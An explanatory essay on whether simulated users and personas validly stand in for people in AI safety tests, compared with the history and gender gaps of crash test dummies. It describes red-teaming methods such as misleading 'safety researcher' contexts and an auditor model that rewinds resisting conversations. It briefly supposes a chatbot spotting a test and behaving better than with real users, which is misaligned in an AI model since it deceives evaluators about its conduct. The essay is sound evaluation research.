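# How valid are simulated humans as proxies in AI safety evaluations?

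## What is a simulated human, and what would make one valid?

A simulated human is anything that takes a person's place in a test, such as a crash-test dummy. To learn how a chatbot will treat an angry customer, a teenager with an eating disorder or a would-be poisoner, developers often write a description of such a person and have a second AI system play that role in a conversation with the chatbot. The chatbot is called the system under test. Evaluators directly observe how it behaves toward the simulated human. Whether they also learn something about people depends on what the simulation needed to get right and whether it got those things right.

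Researchers were already using simulated users to train and test dialogue systems in the 1990s, according to *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026). Large language models, programs that learn to write from enormous amounts of text, made it possible for simulated users to improvise. Given a paragraph about someone, such a model can play that person in an unscripted conversation.

Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Automatons*, place these simulators in a much larger family of AI systems built to imitate people, including replicas of dead relatives and artificial survey respondents. For any such system, they ask who the target is (one particular person, a group, or a generic human), how faithfully the system reproduces the target's characteristics, and how completely. A simulator can be faithful without being complete. It might reproduce the way people phrase a complaint and miss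 everything else about them. They also sort the systems by purpose. A simulated user in a safety test is a tool for studying another system's performance, and it usually replaces a person as well. Replacement can relieve people of harm or drudgery, substitute for them when they are unavailable, or displace them to save money. The same simulated patient may do more than one of these, such as sparing a real patient a dangerous experiment and taking a paid tester's job.

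### Kinds of stand-in

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play someone using the system under test. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes one called Mei Davis in its customer-service tests for AI agents with access to a shop's records. Mei lives in zip code 80217 and wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she will choose whichever saves more money. She is in debt, sad and "very brief". Her written description is the persona, and the model and its instructions together make up the simulator.

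A synthetic victim simulates a person who might come to harm. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) includes part of a conversation with one, an office worker who cannot sleep, has had thoughts of not being here any more, and turns down a crisis line, believing the people there probably have real emergencies to deal with. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) creates thirty profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder, insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from the chatbot, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. It also instructs the simulator to steer toward a safety failure. These synthetic victims are therefore partly attackers, and a failure rate from such a test applies to conversations under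 pressure, which may be quite different from ordinary ones.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, and a scripted red teamer is a fixed script or an automated program that plays the person doing so. The simplest kind is a list of prompts. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, has 1,000 prompts for each category of hazard, written for two personas. The "naive" user asks for the dangerous thing outright, while the "knowledgeable" user adds a misleading context, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes an earlier version, used a typical, a malicious and an at-risk adult, but cautioned that few real people are purely vulnerable or purely malicious. More elaborate programs can react to a refusal, which a list of prompts cannot do. In Meridian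 Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an open-source auditing tool, an "auditor" model reads a short scenario, invents a user to fit it and talks to the target for up to 30 turns by default. If the target resists, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach, but a person in distress is unlikely to talk this way. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the method plays a part in decisions about real products.

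Finally, a human tester can play the role. In *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, opened three accounts as 13-year-olds: Bridget, who is depressed; Sophie, who is fixated on losing weight; and Brad, who wants to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. They sent ChatGPT 20 prompts from each account. They then ran each set 20 more times through the programming interface, for 1,200 responses in all, but these repeat runs were scripted rather than role-played. A human tester brings real typing, impatience and judgment to the part, but is still not a 13-year-old.

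### One conversation, step by step

VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, is an example of the whole procedure. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 100 personas. Clinicians first set the mix at 30 high-risk, 30 medium-risk and 30 low-risk personas, plus 10 at no risk as a control group. Age, gender, money worries, isolation, willingness to disclose and other traits were then assigned at random and independently of one another. Language models drafted the biographies and suggested characteristic phrases, and clinicians checked the phrases. The designers left out race and withhold each persona's name from the simulator, because either might prompt the model to play a stereotype.

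The instructions also state the goal. Mei Davis's goal has to be exact because Yao and colleagues wanted each task to have only one correct outcome. They wrote an instruction, ran a trial, looked for any ambiguity that would let the simulated customer answer differently the next time, and rewrote the instruction to remove it.

The simulator sends the first message. The system under test sees that message but not the persona behind it. After each reply, the simulator writes its next message from the persona and the conversation so far. Because language models pick their words partly by chance, the same persona yields a different conversation on each run. In the shop, the agent can also look up or change an order between messages, and the simulated customer learns of this only if the agent mentions it.

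The rule for ending a simulated conversation affects the result. Mei Davis's simulator emits a special stop signal when she has finished. VERA-MH recommends a cap of 30 turns, and its simulated user may stop earlier if the chatbot seems to have nothing more to offer. Weilnhammer and colleagues stop after ten turns, or as soon as the simulator judges that the chatbot has failed. A test that stops at the first failure can't show whether the chatbot would have corrected itself one message later, and a ten-turn cap misses any failure that first appears later.

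Then comes the score. Where the right outcome is a matter of record, a rule will do. Yao and colleagues compute

r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the shop's database ends up exactly as it should, the second if the agent's messages contained the information the customer needed (for Mei Davis, two sums of money). The product is 1 only when both hold. Even then the agent may have misbehaved, as they point out, for example by processing a return that the customer never confirmed.

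VERA-MH uses another language model to judge the transcript, because no database records whether a reply to a suicidal person was safe. The judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with the gravest harms, and each answer determines the next question. The chatbot is then rated on five dimensions, including whether it detected the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. The test therefore has stand-ins for both the patient and the clinician who would have read the transcript. Belli and colleagues rightly treat these as separate problems, because even a judge that agrees perfectly with clinicians does not make the simulated patient more lifelike.

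### Why test this way at all

Developers use simulated humans partly because they are inexpensive. Belli and colleagues put the cost of taking one provider's system through VERA-MH at around $220 as of May 2026. Automated tests are also fast enough to rerun on each new model before release. Developers can also use a persona with the same biography and instructions to test two chatbots, or two versions of the same chatbot, whereas a human volunteer can't be kept that consistent between sessions. Human red teamers adapt better as a conversation unfolds, but Weilnhammer and colleagues note that human red teaming is laborious and hard to standardize, and that red teamers may settle into stereotyped tactics.

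The ethical reason is stronger. Researchers should not expose a suicidal person to an untested chatbot to see what happens. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) names young people's use of AI and emotional attachment to it as cases where simulation may be the more acceptable way to begin. The paper also describes the alternatives. Logs of real conversations are the most authentic evidence, but companies hold most of them, they raise privacy problems, and they seldom reveal causes. Controlled studies with live participants can establish causes and measure changes in people over time, but they are expensive and somewhat artificial, so they suit a few well-chosen hypotheses better than broad screening.

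Sending the system one prompt and scoring one reply takes less work than any of these. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes fixed prompts for risks known in advance as the usual format. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that single-reply tests cannot detect harms that build up over many exchanges. Their example is a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a standard safety check, yet the system gradually shapes how the student makes decisions and whom the student depends on. Small biases can compound in this way. Warmth that is harmless in one exchange can produce an attachment over many, and some troubling behavior appears only after several turns. Signs of risk from the user can also come late, since people may mention suicidal thoughts in passing, or indirectly, well into a conversation.

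Ibrahim and colleagues also criticize current tests for assuming a single "universal" user, when people differ in dialect, expertise and state of mind, and chatbots respond to those differences. A varied set of personas at least addresses that problem. Their other criticism is that the tests measure what the system produces but not how it affects people. This applies to simulated conversations too, because a simulated student has no decisions to distort and cannot become dependent on anyone. A transcript can show that a chatbot kept up a pattern of replies for thirty turns, but research on people is needed to show that the pattern harms them. After that, as Ibrahim and colleagues allow, cheaper tests can look for the pattern alone.

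### Reliability and validity

Psychologists who design tests distinguish reliability from validity, and *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) applies both concepts to AI. Reliability is how stable a result is when someone repeats the measurement. A thermometer that reads three degrees high every day is reliable, even though its readings are wrong. Validity is how well a test measures what its designers meant it to measure. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) use the history of the thermometer as an illustration. Instrument makers learned from divergent readings that they needed a dependable liquid, and later attempts at calibration changed ideas about what temperature was.

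If a simulated customer is too polite every time, its scores will barely change from run to run, and evaluators may well mistake that consistency for accuracy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can keep producing the same score while leaving out much of what it is supposed to cover.

Validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from a test more than of the test itself. The same conversations with Mei Davis might be good evidence that an agent follows the shop's returns policy but poor evidence that it deals fairly with customers in debt. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes two of the checks that such a conclusion needs. Content validity is whether the test covers the full scope of the thing measured or only the easy part. Criterion validity is whether the score agrees with some outside standard and, in its predictive form, whether it forecasts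 performance in real use. Simulated humans make both harder to establish because they add steps between the score and the harm. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score need not halve the actual harm. With a simulated victim, the persona also stands in for a population, the model's messages for that population's behavior, and the judge's rating for the injury a real person might have suffered.

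### Five questions about a stand-in

"Is the simulator valid?" is therefore too coarse a question. At least five narrower ones hide inside it, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Does the stand-in act like a person? Researchers can compare the length of messages, the tone, or the moment at which people give up. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) lists comparisons of this sort, along with ratings of how natural the messages sound.
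2. Does the system get the same results with it? If a chatbot deals safely with 80 of 100 real people, it should deal safely with about 80 of 100 simulated ones. Calibration error puts a number on the gap.
3. Does it rank systems in the same order? For a buyer choosing between two products, or a developer asking whether the new version is safer than the old, the order may be enough.
4. Does it cover the population? A hundred convincing personas can still all be adults who write standard English and say what is wrong.
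5. Does the system treat it as it would a person? Here even a flawless performance can fail, if the system picks up some other sign that it is in a test and changes its conduct (evaluation awareness).

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. A pharmacy wants a chatbot that tells customers whether their medicines are safe to combine. Of every 100 real customers, 80 list everything they take, and 20 leave something out until the chatbot asks. The pharmacy tests three chatbots on 100 simulated customers, all of whom list everything they take. The figures are the numbers of customers who got safe advice.

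| Chatbot | Forthcoming customers (of 80) | Reticent customers (of 20) | All real customers (of 100) | Simulated customers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| B | 72 | 0 | 72 | 90 |
| C | 76 | 19 | 95 | 95 |

If only A and B are compared, the simulated customers rank them correctly, with A ahead. But the scores are wrong by 10 points for A and 18 for B, and both errors make the systems look better than they are. Someone reading the simulated conversations one at a time would probably find nothing amiss, because each could have come from a real, forthcoming customer. The problem is that together they don't cover the range of real customers. When C, which is good at asking follow-up questions, is added, the same simulated customers produce the wrong ranking, even though their score for C happens to be exactly right. A scores highest with them, while real customers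 are safest with C.

Researchers studying search and conversational assistants already distinguish between some of these questions. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (2024) defines resembling real users and correctly predicting a system's performance as two objectives, and cautions that progress on one does not necessarily bring progress on the other. *AutoSim* (2026) also treats agreeing with an official ranking of search systems and behaving like a user as separate properties.

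The pharmacy's table is not enough to answer the fifth question. Suppose the simulated customers had included the right share of reticent ones, but chatbot A had recognized the test and asked more careful questions than it asks real customers. It could still have scored the same 100 against the same 90. More varied personas would not fix this problem, so it would need a different remedy.

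## How did crash test dummies become accepted evidence about people?

A crash test dummy, officially an anthropomorphic test device, is an instrumented mechanical model of a human body. It cannot bleed, and its steel ribs are meant to survive the crash, so engineers can't tell by examining it whether a person would have been hurt. They can use only its sensor readings, such as the force on the neck or the distance the breastbone moved toward the spine. Before those readings could count as evidence about people, researchers had to build dummies that respond consistently across tests. They also had to learn from human bodies which readings go with which injuries, and that work continues.

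### From volunteers to dummies

John Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, rode rocket sleds in the 1940s and 1950s to learn how much deceleration a body could bear. In a 1998 report, the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traced its limit on chest acceleration (60 g, or 60 times the acceleration of gravity) partly to his research. Volunteers can show how a living body moves, but only in impacts mild enough to be safe. Researchers can put a cadaver through a severe crash and count the broken ribs. But a carmaker can't compare two seat belts on the same cadaver, because each can be used only once and no two have quite the same build or age.

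Engineers built dummies to test aircraft ejection seats before they built them for cars. According to Humanetics, a company descended from the early dummy makers, they tested the seats with flour sacks and sandbags until Samuel Alderson's laboratory and Sierra Engineering built a dummy called Sierra Sam.

| Dummy | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Sam | 1949, or after 1952 | A humanlike dummy for ejection seats and pilot restraints |
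| VIP series | 1966 or 1968 | The first dummies designed for car crashes |
| Hybrid I | 1971 | A General Motors combination of VIP features and Sierra parts |
| Hybrid II | 1972–73 | Better shoulders, spine and knees |
| Hybrid III | 1976–78 | A new neck and chest, with more sensors |
| THOR | 1995 (first prototype) | A more humanlike response and more instruments |

Some of these dates are uncertain because the company's accounts differ. In its timeline, Alderson's laboratory built Sierra Sam in 1949, but in its narrative, Alderson founded the laboratory in 1952. The two accounts also differ by two years on the VIP series and on Hybrid III. One firm date for Hybrid III falls between the two the company gives. In October 1977, *Hybrid III* (Foster, Kortge and Wolanin, 1977) presented test results for three prototypes at a conference named after Stapp.

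### The specification goes to court

By 1971 NHTSA wanted new cars to protect occupants without requiring them to do anything, which in practice meant airbags. Only 20 to 30 percent of occupants were using lap belts. A car would pass if the readings from its dummies stayed within limits in a set of crashes, including a 30 mph collision with a fixed barrier. The agency relied on J963, a document from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), to specify the dummy. Chrysler, Jeep, American Motors, Ford and an association of car importers challenged the rule in court.

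In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the requirement for automatic protection but rejected the dummy used to test it. US law required safety standards to be "stated in objective terms", which the judges took to mean that a test repeated under identical conditions must give identical results, and that instruments, not anyone's opinion, must decide whether a car passes. J963, the dummy's specification, fell short in at least three places, so two laboratories could follow it faithfully and reach opposite verdicts on the same car. It allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changes the forces on the head. It also allowed enough variation in the chest for two acceptable dummies to record very different decelerations, and it had no specific requirements for how the head was built.

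The SAE's own dummy subcommittee had warned in 1971 that J963 described a research tool and could serve only as a guide. NHTSA replied that nothing better was available. It also promised not to fault a carmaker if the agency's test results differed from the company's only because of the dummies. The court called this promise illusory because officials would still have to judge whether the dummies were to blame.

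The carmakers also complained that the dummy was a poor predictor of human response. The Sixth Circuit expressly declined to rule on that complaint, having already found the dummy inadequate for testing. The decision is therefore about reliability and leaves validity open. A later appeals court, in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, summarized it as also finding that the dummies had failed to replicate several characteristics of the human body, but the 1972 opinion did not go that far.

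Judge William Miller dissented from the ruling on the dummy. He argued that the law required the safety limits to be objective, but not the instrument used to check them, and that the ruling would indefinitely postpone a device that promised to save lives. The delay was a real drawback, since the majority put off the airbag requirement until a reasonable time after NHTSA had specified a better dummy. But I think the majority's concern was more than a technicality.

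 A carmaker facing heavy penalties cannot design for a test whose outcome depends on which dummy the inspector brings.

Rhule recounts in a paper for NHTSA that the agency wrote new specifications after the ruling and created Part 572 of the federal regulations in 1973 to hold them. Hybrid II was the first dummy included. The agency had already noticed that it could specify a dummy's design down to the blueprint, because the dummy was a measuring instrument, not a product it regulated.

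### Keeping every dummy the same

Engineers distinguish repeatability, when one dummy gives the same reading when a test is repeated, from reproducibility, when two dummies of the same design give the same reading. Foster and colleagues checked both by running their three Hybrid III prototypes on a crash sled. Hybrid III was as repeatable as the dummy then specified in the regulations and significantly more reproducible.

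Laboratories also have to show that each individual dummy still responds as it should. In a certification test, technicians might drop the detached head onto a hard plate or swing a weight into the chest, then check that the reading falls within a set range. Passing shows that the dummy behaves like others of its design, but it does not establish that the design behaves like a person.

Even keeping dummies identical to one another takes constant work. The small female version of Hybrid III entered the regulations in 2000. In a January rule, NHTSA (2025) acknowledged that no manufacturer had ever made a chest jacket for it that met the specification. The jacket is a zippered vest of vinyl and foam that represents flesh. Part of the problem was that the two sheets of the official drawing put the breasts in different places. Two companies made jackets of different shapes, and studies in the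 mid-2000s found that their dummies performed differently in the kinds of test the law requires. From about 2006, the agency tested each car with whichever brand of jacket the carmaker had used. This was predictable for carmakers, but it meant that an official result could depend on the brand of jacket.

Repeated crashes loosened six screws in the dummy's steel backbone. The screws rattled and added noise to the chest signals, so technicians had to keep taking the dummy apart to tighten them. SAE published a fix in 2011 and a common jacket design in 2013. NHTSA's rule, which took effect in February 2025, added both to the federal specification, with some extra measurements for the jacket.

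### How humanlike is the dummy?

Biofidelity is how closely a dummy's response matches that of human bodies under the same impact. To measure it, researchers strike or load several cadavers in the same way, adjust the results for differences in body size, and plot the range of responses. This range, called a corridor, becomes the design target for the dummy. Researchers also use volunteers when the loads can be gentle. NHTSA's *Biomechanics* page, for example, describes slow loading tests on child volunteers, done because researchers know little about how a child's shoulder responds.

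One way to score biofidelity is to divide the difference between the dummy's response and the average human response by the spread among the humans. Suppose that cadaver chests compress by 60 mm on average in some impact, and typically differ from that average by 6 mm. A dummy chest that compresses by 66 mm scores 1, about as far from the average as a typical cadaver. One that compresses by 78 mm scores 3. Real scoring compares whole curves over time, but the principle is similar. If the cadavers varied widely, a dummy can get a good score even when its response is far from the average.

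Foster and colleagues compared Hybrid III's head, neck, chest and knees with data from cadavers and a limited number of volunteers. The new parts matched the human data significantly better than the older dummy's did. Foster and colleagues still called Hybrid III "far from the 'ultimate' test dummy". It offered no substantial improvement in side impacts, and they expected this and other improvements to have to wait for more human data. Two years later NHTSA commissioned a separate side-impact dummy.

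Even in frontal crashes, a dummy can be humanlike at one speed and not at another. Horsch and Schneider reported in 1988 that Hybrid III's chest responded realistically to impacts at 4.6 meters per second and above, but might be too stiff below that. In 30 mph sled tests, belts and airbags compressed the chest at only about 2 to 3.5 meters per second. A chest that is too stiff compresses less, so its sensor reads low and the car looks safer than it is. NHTSA acknowledged in its 1998 report that this could cause tests to underpredict injury.

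The dummy's neck, by contrast, exaggerated the load, and NHTSA dealt with this by changing the limit instead of the neck. In computer simulations of an airbag opening against a driver sitting too close, the backward bending load on the dummy's neck was about 2.4 times that on a more humanlike one. NHTSA proposed a reference value of 125 newton-meters for the dummy, up from an earlier value of 57 based on human tolerance. An imperfect stand-in can still be useful if researchers know how its readings differ from a person's and correct for the difference. That correction requires evidence from a source other than the dummy, in this case computer simulations.

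### From a reading to a risk of injury

An injury risk curve is a formula that turns a dummy's sensor reading into a probability of injury for a person. For its chest curves, NHTSA compiled 71 sled tests in which researchers at three laboratories had put cadavers through simulated frontal crashes with various combinations of belts, airbags and knee padding. Bands around the chest measured how far it compressed. The researchers then graded the injuries they found by X-ray and autopsy on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, where 3 means serious. In these tests, every chest injury of grade 3 or above involved broken ribs or associated tears in soft tissue.

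The agency fitted the results with logistic regression, a method that finds the S-shaped curve best relating a measurement to the chance of an outcome. In a later revision it dropped eight of the tests. In four of them the head had hit the sun visor, and in the other four the recorded injuries were worse than in similar tests at higher speeds, for no clear reason. The revised curve for the average male Hybrid III is

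p = 1 / (1 + e^(3.7124 − 0.0475D))

where D is the greatest chest compression in millimeters and p is the probability of a serious or worse chest injury. At two inches, or 50.8 mm, the exponent is 3.7124 − 2.4130 = 1.2994. Since e^1.2994 is about 3.67, p is 1/4.67, or 21 percent. At three inches, or 76.2 mm, the exponent falls to 0.0929 and p rises to 48 percent. Three inches was the legal limit at the time of the 1998 report. The agency later proposed 63 mm, at which the same formula gives 33 percent.

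These percentages are for living drivers, and the cadavers' risks were higher. The cadavers' average age was 58, against about 30 for drivers in frontal crashes. Animal experiments had found 26 percent fewer rib fractures in live animals than in dead ones at the same chest compression, and autopsies reveal fractures that X-rays miss. For these reasons, NHTSA treated a 50 percent risk for the cadavers as about 25 percent for living drivers. The evidence supports lowering the estimate for living drivers, but NHTSA had to use judgment to decide by how much.

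Mertz and colleagues had taken another route in 1991. They compared the dummy's chest compression under a shoulder belt with the injuries of real car occupants in similar crashes. Their results and NHTSA's are far apart:

| Chest compression | Cadavers, before correction | Living drivers, after NHTSA's correction | Belted occupants, Mertz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inches (50.8 mm) | 45% | 21% | 40% |
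| 3 inches (76.2 mm) | 73% | 48% | 95% |

Some of the gap may be due to the restraints, since Mertz and colleagues studied shoulder belts and the sled tests included airbags. But the dummy's reading is the same across each row, and it can't predict injury by itself. The prediction depends on the human data underlying the curve, including which humans researchers chose and how they corrected for differences between those humans and the people in the cars.

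The disagreement does not matter for some purposes, such as ranking designs. According to ISO (1995), the international standards body, engineers compare shoulder belts in a given simulated crash and judge the one that compresses the dummy's breastbone least to be the safest. Any curve that rises with compression will rank the belts in the same order. But the ranking still depends on the sensor being in the right place. Hybrid III has one gauge for chest compression, at the center. In the 71 cadaver tests, the chest compressed most at the corresponding spot only a quarter of the time. Compression there was also the weakest predictor of injury among the measures NHTSA tried, and in the 1998 analysis its relationship with injury was not statistically significant. A belt that shifted the load to the lower ribs might therefore score better without being any safer.

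NHTSA also checked its curves against records of real crashes. For the chest, it used an index that combined compression and acceleration. In 1998, the index predicted that about 20 percent of unbelted front-seat occupants in severe frontal crashes would suffer a serious chest injury, but the records showed 27 percent in cars with airbags and 34 percent in all cars. The index overestimated the risk for belted occupants, predicting 19 to 24 percent when the records showed 7 to 14 percent. NHTSA considered this reasonable agreement, which seems generous for the belted group.

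The neck injury curve needed a larger correction. Researchers had derived it by placing pigs near opening airbags and matching their injuries to readings from a child dummy in the same position. When applied to crash tests with belted adult dummies, the curve predicted neck injuries in about 20 percent of cases, while crash records showed 3 to 5 percent. The agency shifted the curve to fit the records more closely. This probably improved the predictions, but the same records could no longer be used to test the curve independently.

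Researchers have continued to revise how they infer human injury risk from dummy measurements, while the dummy has stayed much the same. Kent and Patrie (2004) used 93 cadaver tests to develop new chest injury risk curves, considering age at death, sex and type of restraint as well as chest compression. When NHTSA (2008) revised its star ratings for car buyers, it began estimating chest injury risk from chest compression instead of chest acceleration. It chose an age-dependent curve by Laituri and colleagues over its own published compression curve, explaining that it had not used its own curve to set the legal limits.

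In its 2008 decision, NHTSA also left the large male Hybrid III out of the frontal ratings because nobody had yet evaluated that dummy's repeatability. It was willing to use the average male and small female dummies in the front seat. It had tried them in the back seat too, but the preliminary results did not match what happened to people in real crashes, so it did not rate back seats in the frontal test.

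## Whom did crash test dummies leave out, and how was that found?

In the crash test behind NHTSA's frontal star rating, the average male Hybrid III dummy sits in the driver's seat and the small female version sits beside it. Officials told the US Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, that the male dummy represents the average adult of either sex and the female dummy represents smaller adults and older children (*Vehicle Safety*, 2023). They considered this the best way to cover a wide range of bodies without paying for more crash tests. But most licensed drivers in the US are women (McMurray and McAvoy, *Car-crash injury risks are higher for women*, 2025).

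### The average man and his scaled-down companion

The average male dummy weighs 171 pounds and represents a man 5 feet 9 inches tall. Researchers did most of their early cadaver work on the bodies of similar men, so they knew more about these men's injuries than about anyone else's. To represent other adults, engineers scaled the dummy down to a small woman and up to a large man.

The small female dummy weighs 108 pounds and represents a "5th percentile" woman, meaning that about 95 percent of women were bigger when researchers took the measurements behind the design. Because its body parts keep the male dummy's proportions, it lacks the wider hips and lower center of gravity typical of women, both of which can affect how a seat belt fits. Researchers also largely scaled its injury limits from the male dummy's. According to GAO, the average American woman now weighs 161 pounds, 10 pounds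 less than the male dummy and 53 pounds more than the female one.

NHTSA adopted this dummy partly because airbags had been killing and injuring small people who sat close to the steering wheel. It seems to have helped, since one study of Florida crashes found that women's risk of severe injury fell after the agency began requiring the dummy. In 2009 the agency also began requiring a small female dummy in the driver's seat for a test that simulates hitting a pole sideways, because crash records showed that people of 5 feet 4 inches or less suffered a disproportionate share of the serious injuries. Carmakers responded with side airbags that protect shorter people too. But a dummy that is a scaled-down man is much less informative about the dangers of having a woman's body than about the dangers of being small.

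### What the injury records showed

Casualty counts alone don't reveal the problem, because most Americans killed or injured in crashes are men. Researchers therefore had to estimate what would happen to a man and a woman in similar crashes. They used national samples of police-reported crashes that recorded each person's injuries and the damage to the car, and adjusted statistically for differences in the crashes and the people.

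*Vulnerability of female drivers involved in motor vehicle crashes* (Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall, 2011) examined US crashes from 1998 to 2008 and found that, among drivers wearing seat belts, women's odds of severe injury were 47 percent higher than men's.

The most quoted figure comes from a 2019 study by Jason Forman and colleagues at the University of Virginia, which found that women's odds of serious injury in a frontal crash were 73 percent higher than men's, according to *Study*, the university's own report (Samarrai, 2019). The sample, as MinnPost (2019) describes it, covered 22,854 frontal crashes between 1998 and 2015 and 31,254 people aged 13 to 97, almost evenly divided between men and women. Everyone wore a three-point belt. The researchers adjusted for collision severity, the person's age, height and body mass index, and whether the car was built before 2009. Since the comparison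 already allows for height, women's shorter stature alone can't explain the result.

News reports often turn this into "73 percent more likely", which is not quite the same. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 2 of every 100 men in some kind of crash are seriously injured. If the odds for women are 73 percent higher, about 3.4 of every 100 women would be seriously injured, a 70 percent increase in risk. If the figure for men were 30 in 100, the same increase in odds would give about 43 in 100 for women, a 42 percent increase in risk. The increases in odds and risk are close only when the injury is rare.

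The gap was widest in the legs and feet. NHTSA had found the same pattern in 2013, when it estimated that women's risk was 80 percent higher than men's for leg injuries and 26 percent higher for chest injuries. But the dummies in its tests have no sensors in the lower legs, so a carmaker could improve every reading that counts toward the rating without learning anything about the injuries where women's extra risk is greatest.

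### Deaths are a separate question

Women's extra risk of dying is much smaller than their extra risk of injury, and has fallen. Measuring the extra risk of dying requires a different method because the national file of fatal crashes leaves out crashes that everybody survived. In 2013 NHTSA used double-pair comparison, which uses the other person in the front seat to gauge how bad the crash was.

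To use invented numbers, suppose that 100 drivers die for every 100 passengers in cars where both are men, and 117 drivers die for every 100 passengers in cars with a female driver and a male passenger. The passengers are men in both groups, so if they are of similar ages, the difference suggests that a woman's risk of death is 17 percent higher than a man's in the same seat. NHTSA estimated the same 17 percent difference from crashes between 1975 and 2010, with a margin of 1.5 percentage points either way. The gap was wider among young adults and much narrower among the elderly. In the oldest group, women drivers were less likely to die than men.

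Many of those cars were built before airbags were common. NHTSA published a new analysis in 2022 with crashes up to 2019, and GAO gives its results with their margins of error:

| Model years | Women's extra risk of death | Range allowed by the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1999 | 19.9% | 18.6% to 21.2% |
| 2000–2020 | 9.4% | 7.2% to 11.6% |
| 2015–2020 | 2.9% | −6.9% to 12.7% |

NHTSA's *Interim Report to Congress on Crash Test Dummies* (2022) describes this as a drop from 18.3 percent, for all model years up to 2009, to 2.9 percent. The decline is real, since the estimate for cars from 2010 onward is 6.3 percent and the difference between that and 18.3 percent is statistically significant. The 2.9 percent figure is much less certain because few people had yet died in cars that new. It is compatible with no gap or with one as large as the 9.4 percent for all cars since 2000.

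An average for all ages can also hide a gap among younger people. Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, found that women in their twenties to forties were about 20 percent more likely to die than men of the same age in matched situations. Their data go back to 1975, so this figure also reflects many old cars.

### Is it the body or the car?

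Men and women tend to be in different kinds of crashes. Women tend to drive smaller, lighter vehicles, and when a man's and a woman's car collide from the side or rear, the woman is more often in the car that is struck. Brumbelow and Jermakian, vehicle safety researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by auto insurers, argued in *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males* (2021) that earlier studies had not taken enough account of these differences. Those studies mostly measured severity by the car's change in speed during the impact, which doesn't fully capture the effect of being in the lighter car or of a blow that misses the car's strongest parts.

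They restricted the comparison to more similar crashes and adjusted for the vehicle's weight, its crash test rating and other differences. All the gaps between women and men shrank. In frontal crashes, women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were still 2.23 times men's (95 percent confidence interval 1.42 to 3.51), and the extra injuries were mainly to the arms and legs. The odds of serious injury to the rest of the body were nearly equal (a ratio of 0.98). In side crashes, no difference was statistically significant. They concluded that much of the remaining gap came from the vehicles and the crashes, and that women's limbs might still need some extra protection.

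This is a good objection to treating 73 percent as a measure of female anatomy. It is weaker as evidence that anatomy makes no difference to serious injuries, because the interval around 0.98 runs from 0.56 to 1.7, so women's odds could be 44 percent lower than men's or 70 percent higher. Differences between men's and women's crashes can also bias the comparison in either direction. *BMI and Risk of Serious Upper Body Injury Following Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2010), a study of 10,941 drivers, found that the men had heavier vehicles but also more violent impacts, while the women were more often belted and drove somewhat newer cars. Failing to adjust for vehicle weight makes women look more vulnerable than they are, while failing to adjust for seat belts or the violence of the impact makes them look less vulnerable.

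The dispute affects which remedy to choose. If a woman breaks her ribs because a pickup truck hit her small car, testing cars with a more lifelike dummy may do little to prevent such injuries. Making trucks less dangerous to small cars might do more.

In 2026 NHTSA published a larger study, using crashes from 2000 to 2015 and from 2017 to 2022. Of its 150 statistical models for different injuries and types of crash, 39 (26 percent) showed a significantly higher risk for women. If sex made no difference, chance would produce about seven or eight significant results in either direction, so 39 is hard to dismiss, although the models overlap. In frontal crashes, women's risk of a moderate or worse injury was 46 percent higher than men's overall and 128 percent higher for the foot and ankle.

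The agency's press release presented the study as proof that the US needs a new female dummy, but the details in NHTSA's report to Congress, *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), are less conclusive. Most differences in side and rear crashes were not significant. In frontal crashes, the differences in moderate or worse injuries to the neck, chest and abdomen were not significant either, nor were most differences in serious injuries. On these points the regulator and the insurers' researchers agree more than their public positions suggest. Both find a clear excess of limb injuries among women in frontal crashes, and neither has clear evidence of an excess of serious injuries to the head or trunk.

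### A better small woman

On November 20, 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced the specifications of a new dummy, THOR-05F (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design*, 2025). Its designers based its shape and crash response on female bodies. It has more than 150 sensors, including some in the lower legs, so it can measure the injuries that the older dummy misses.

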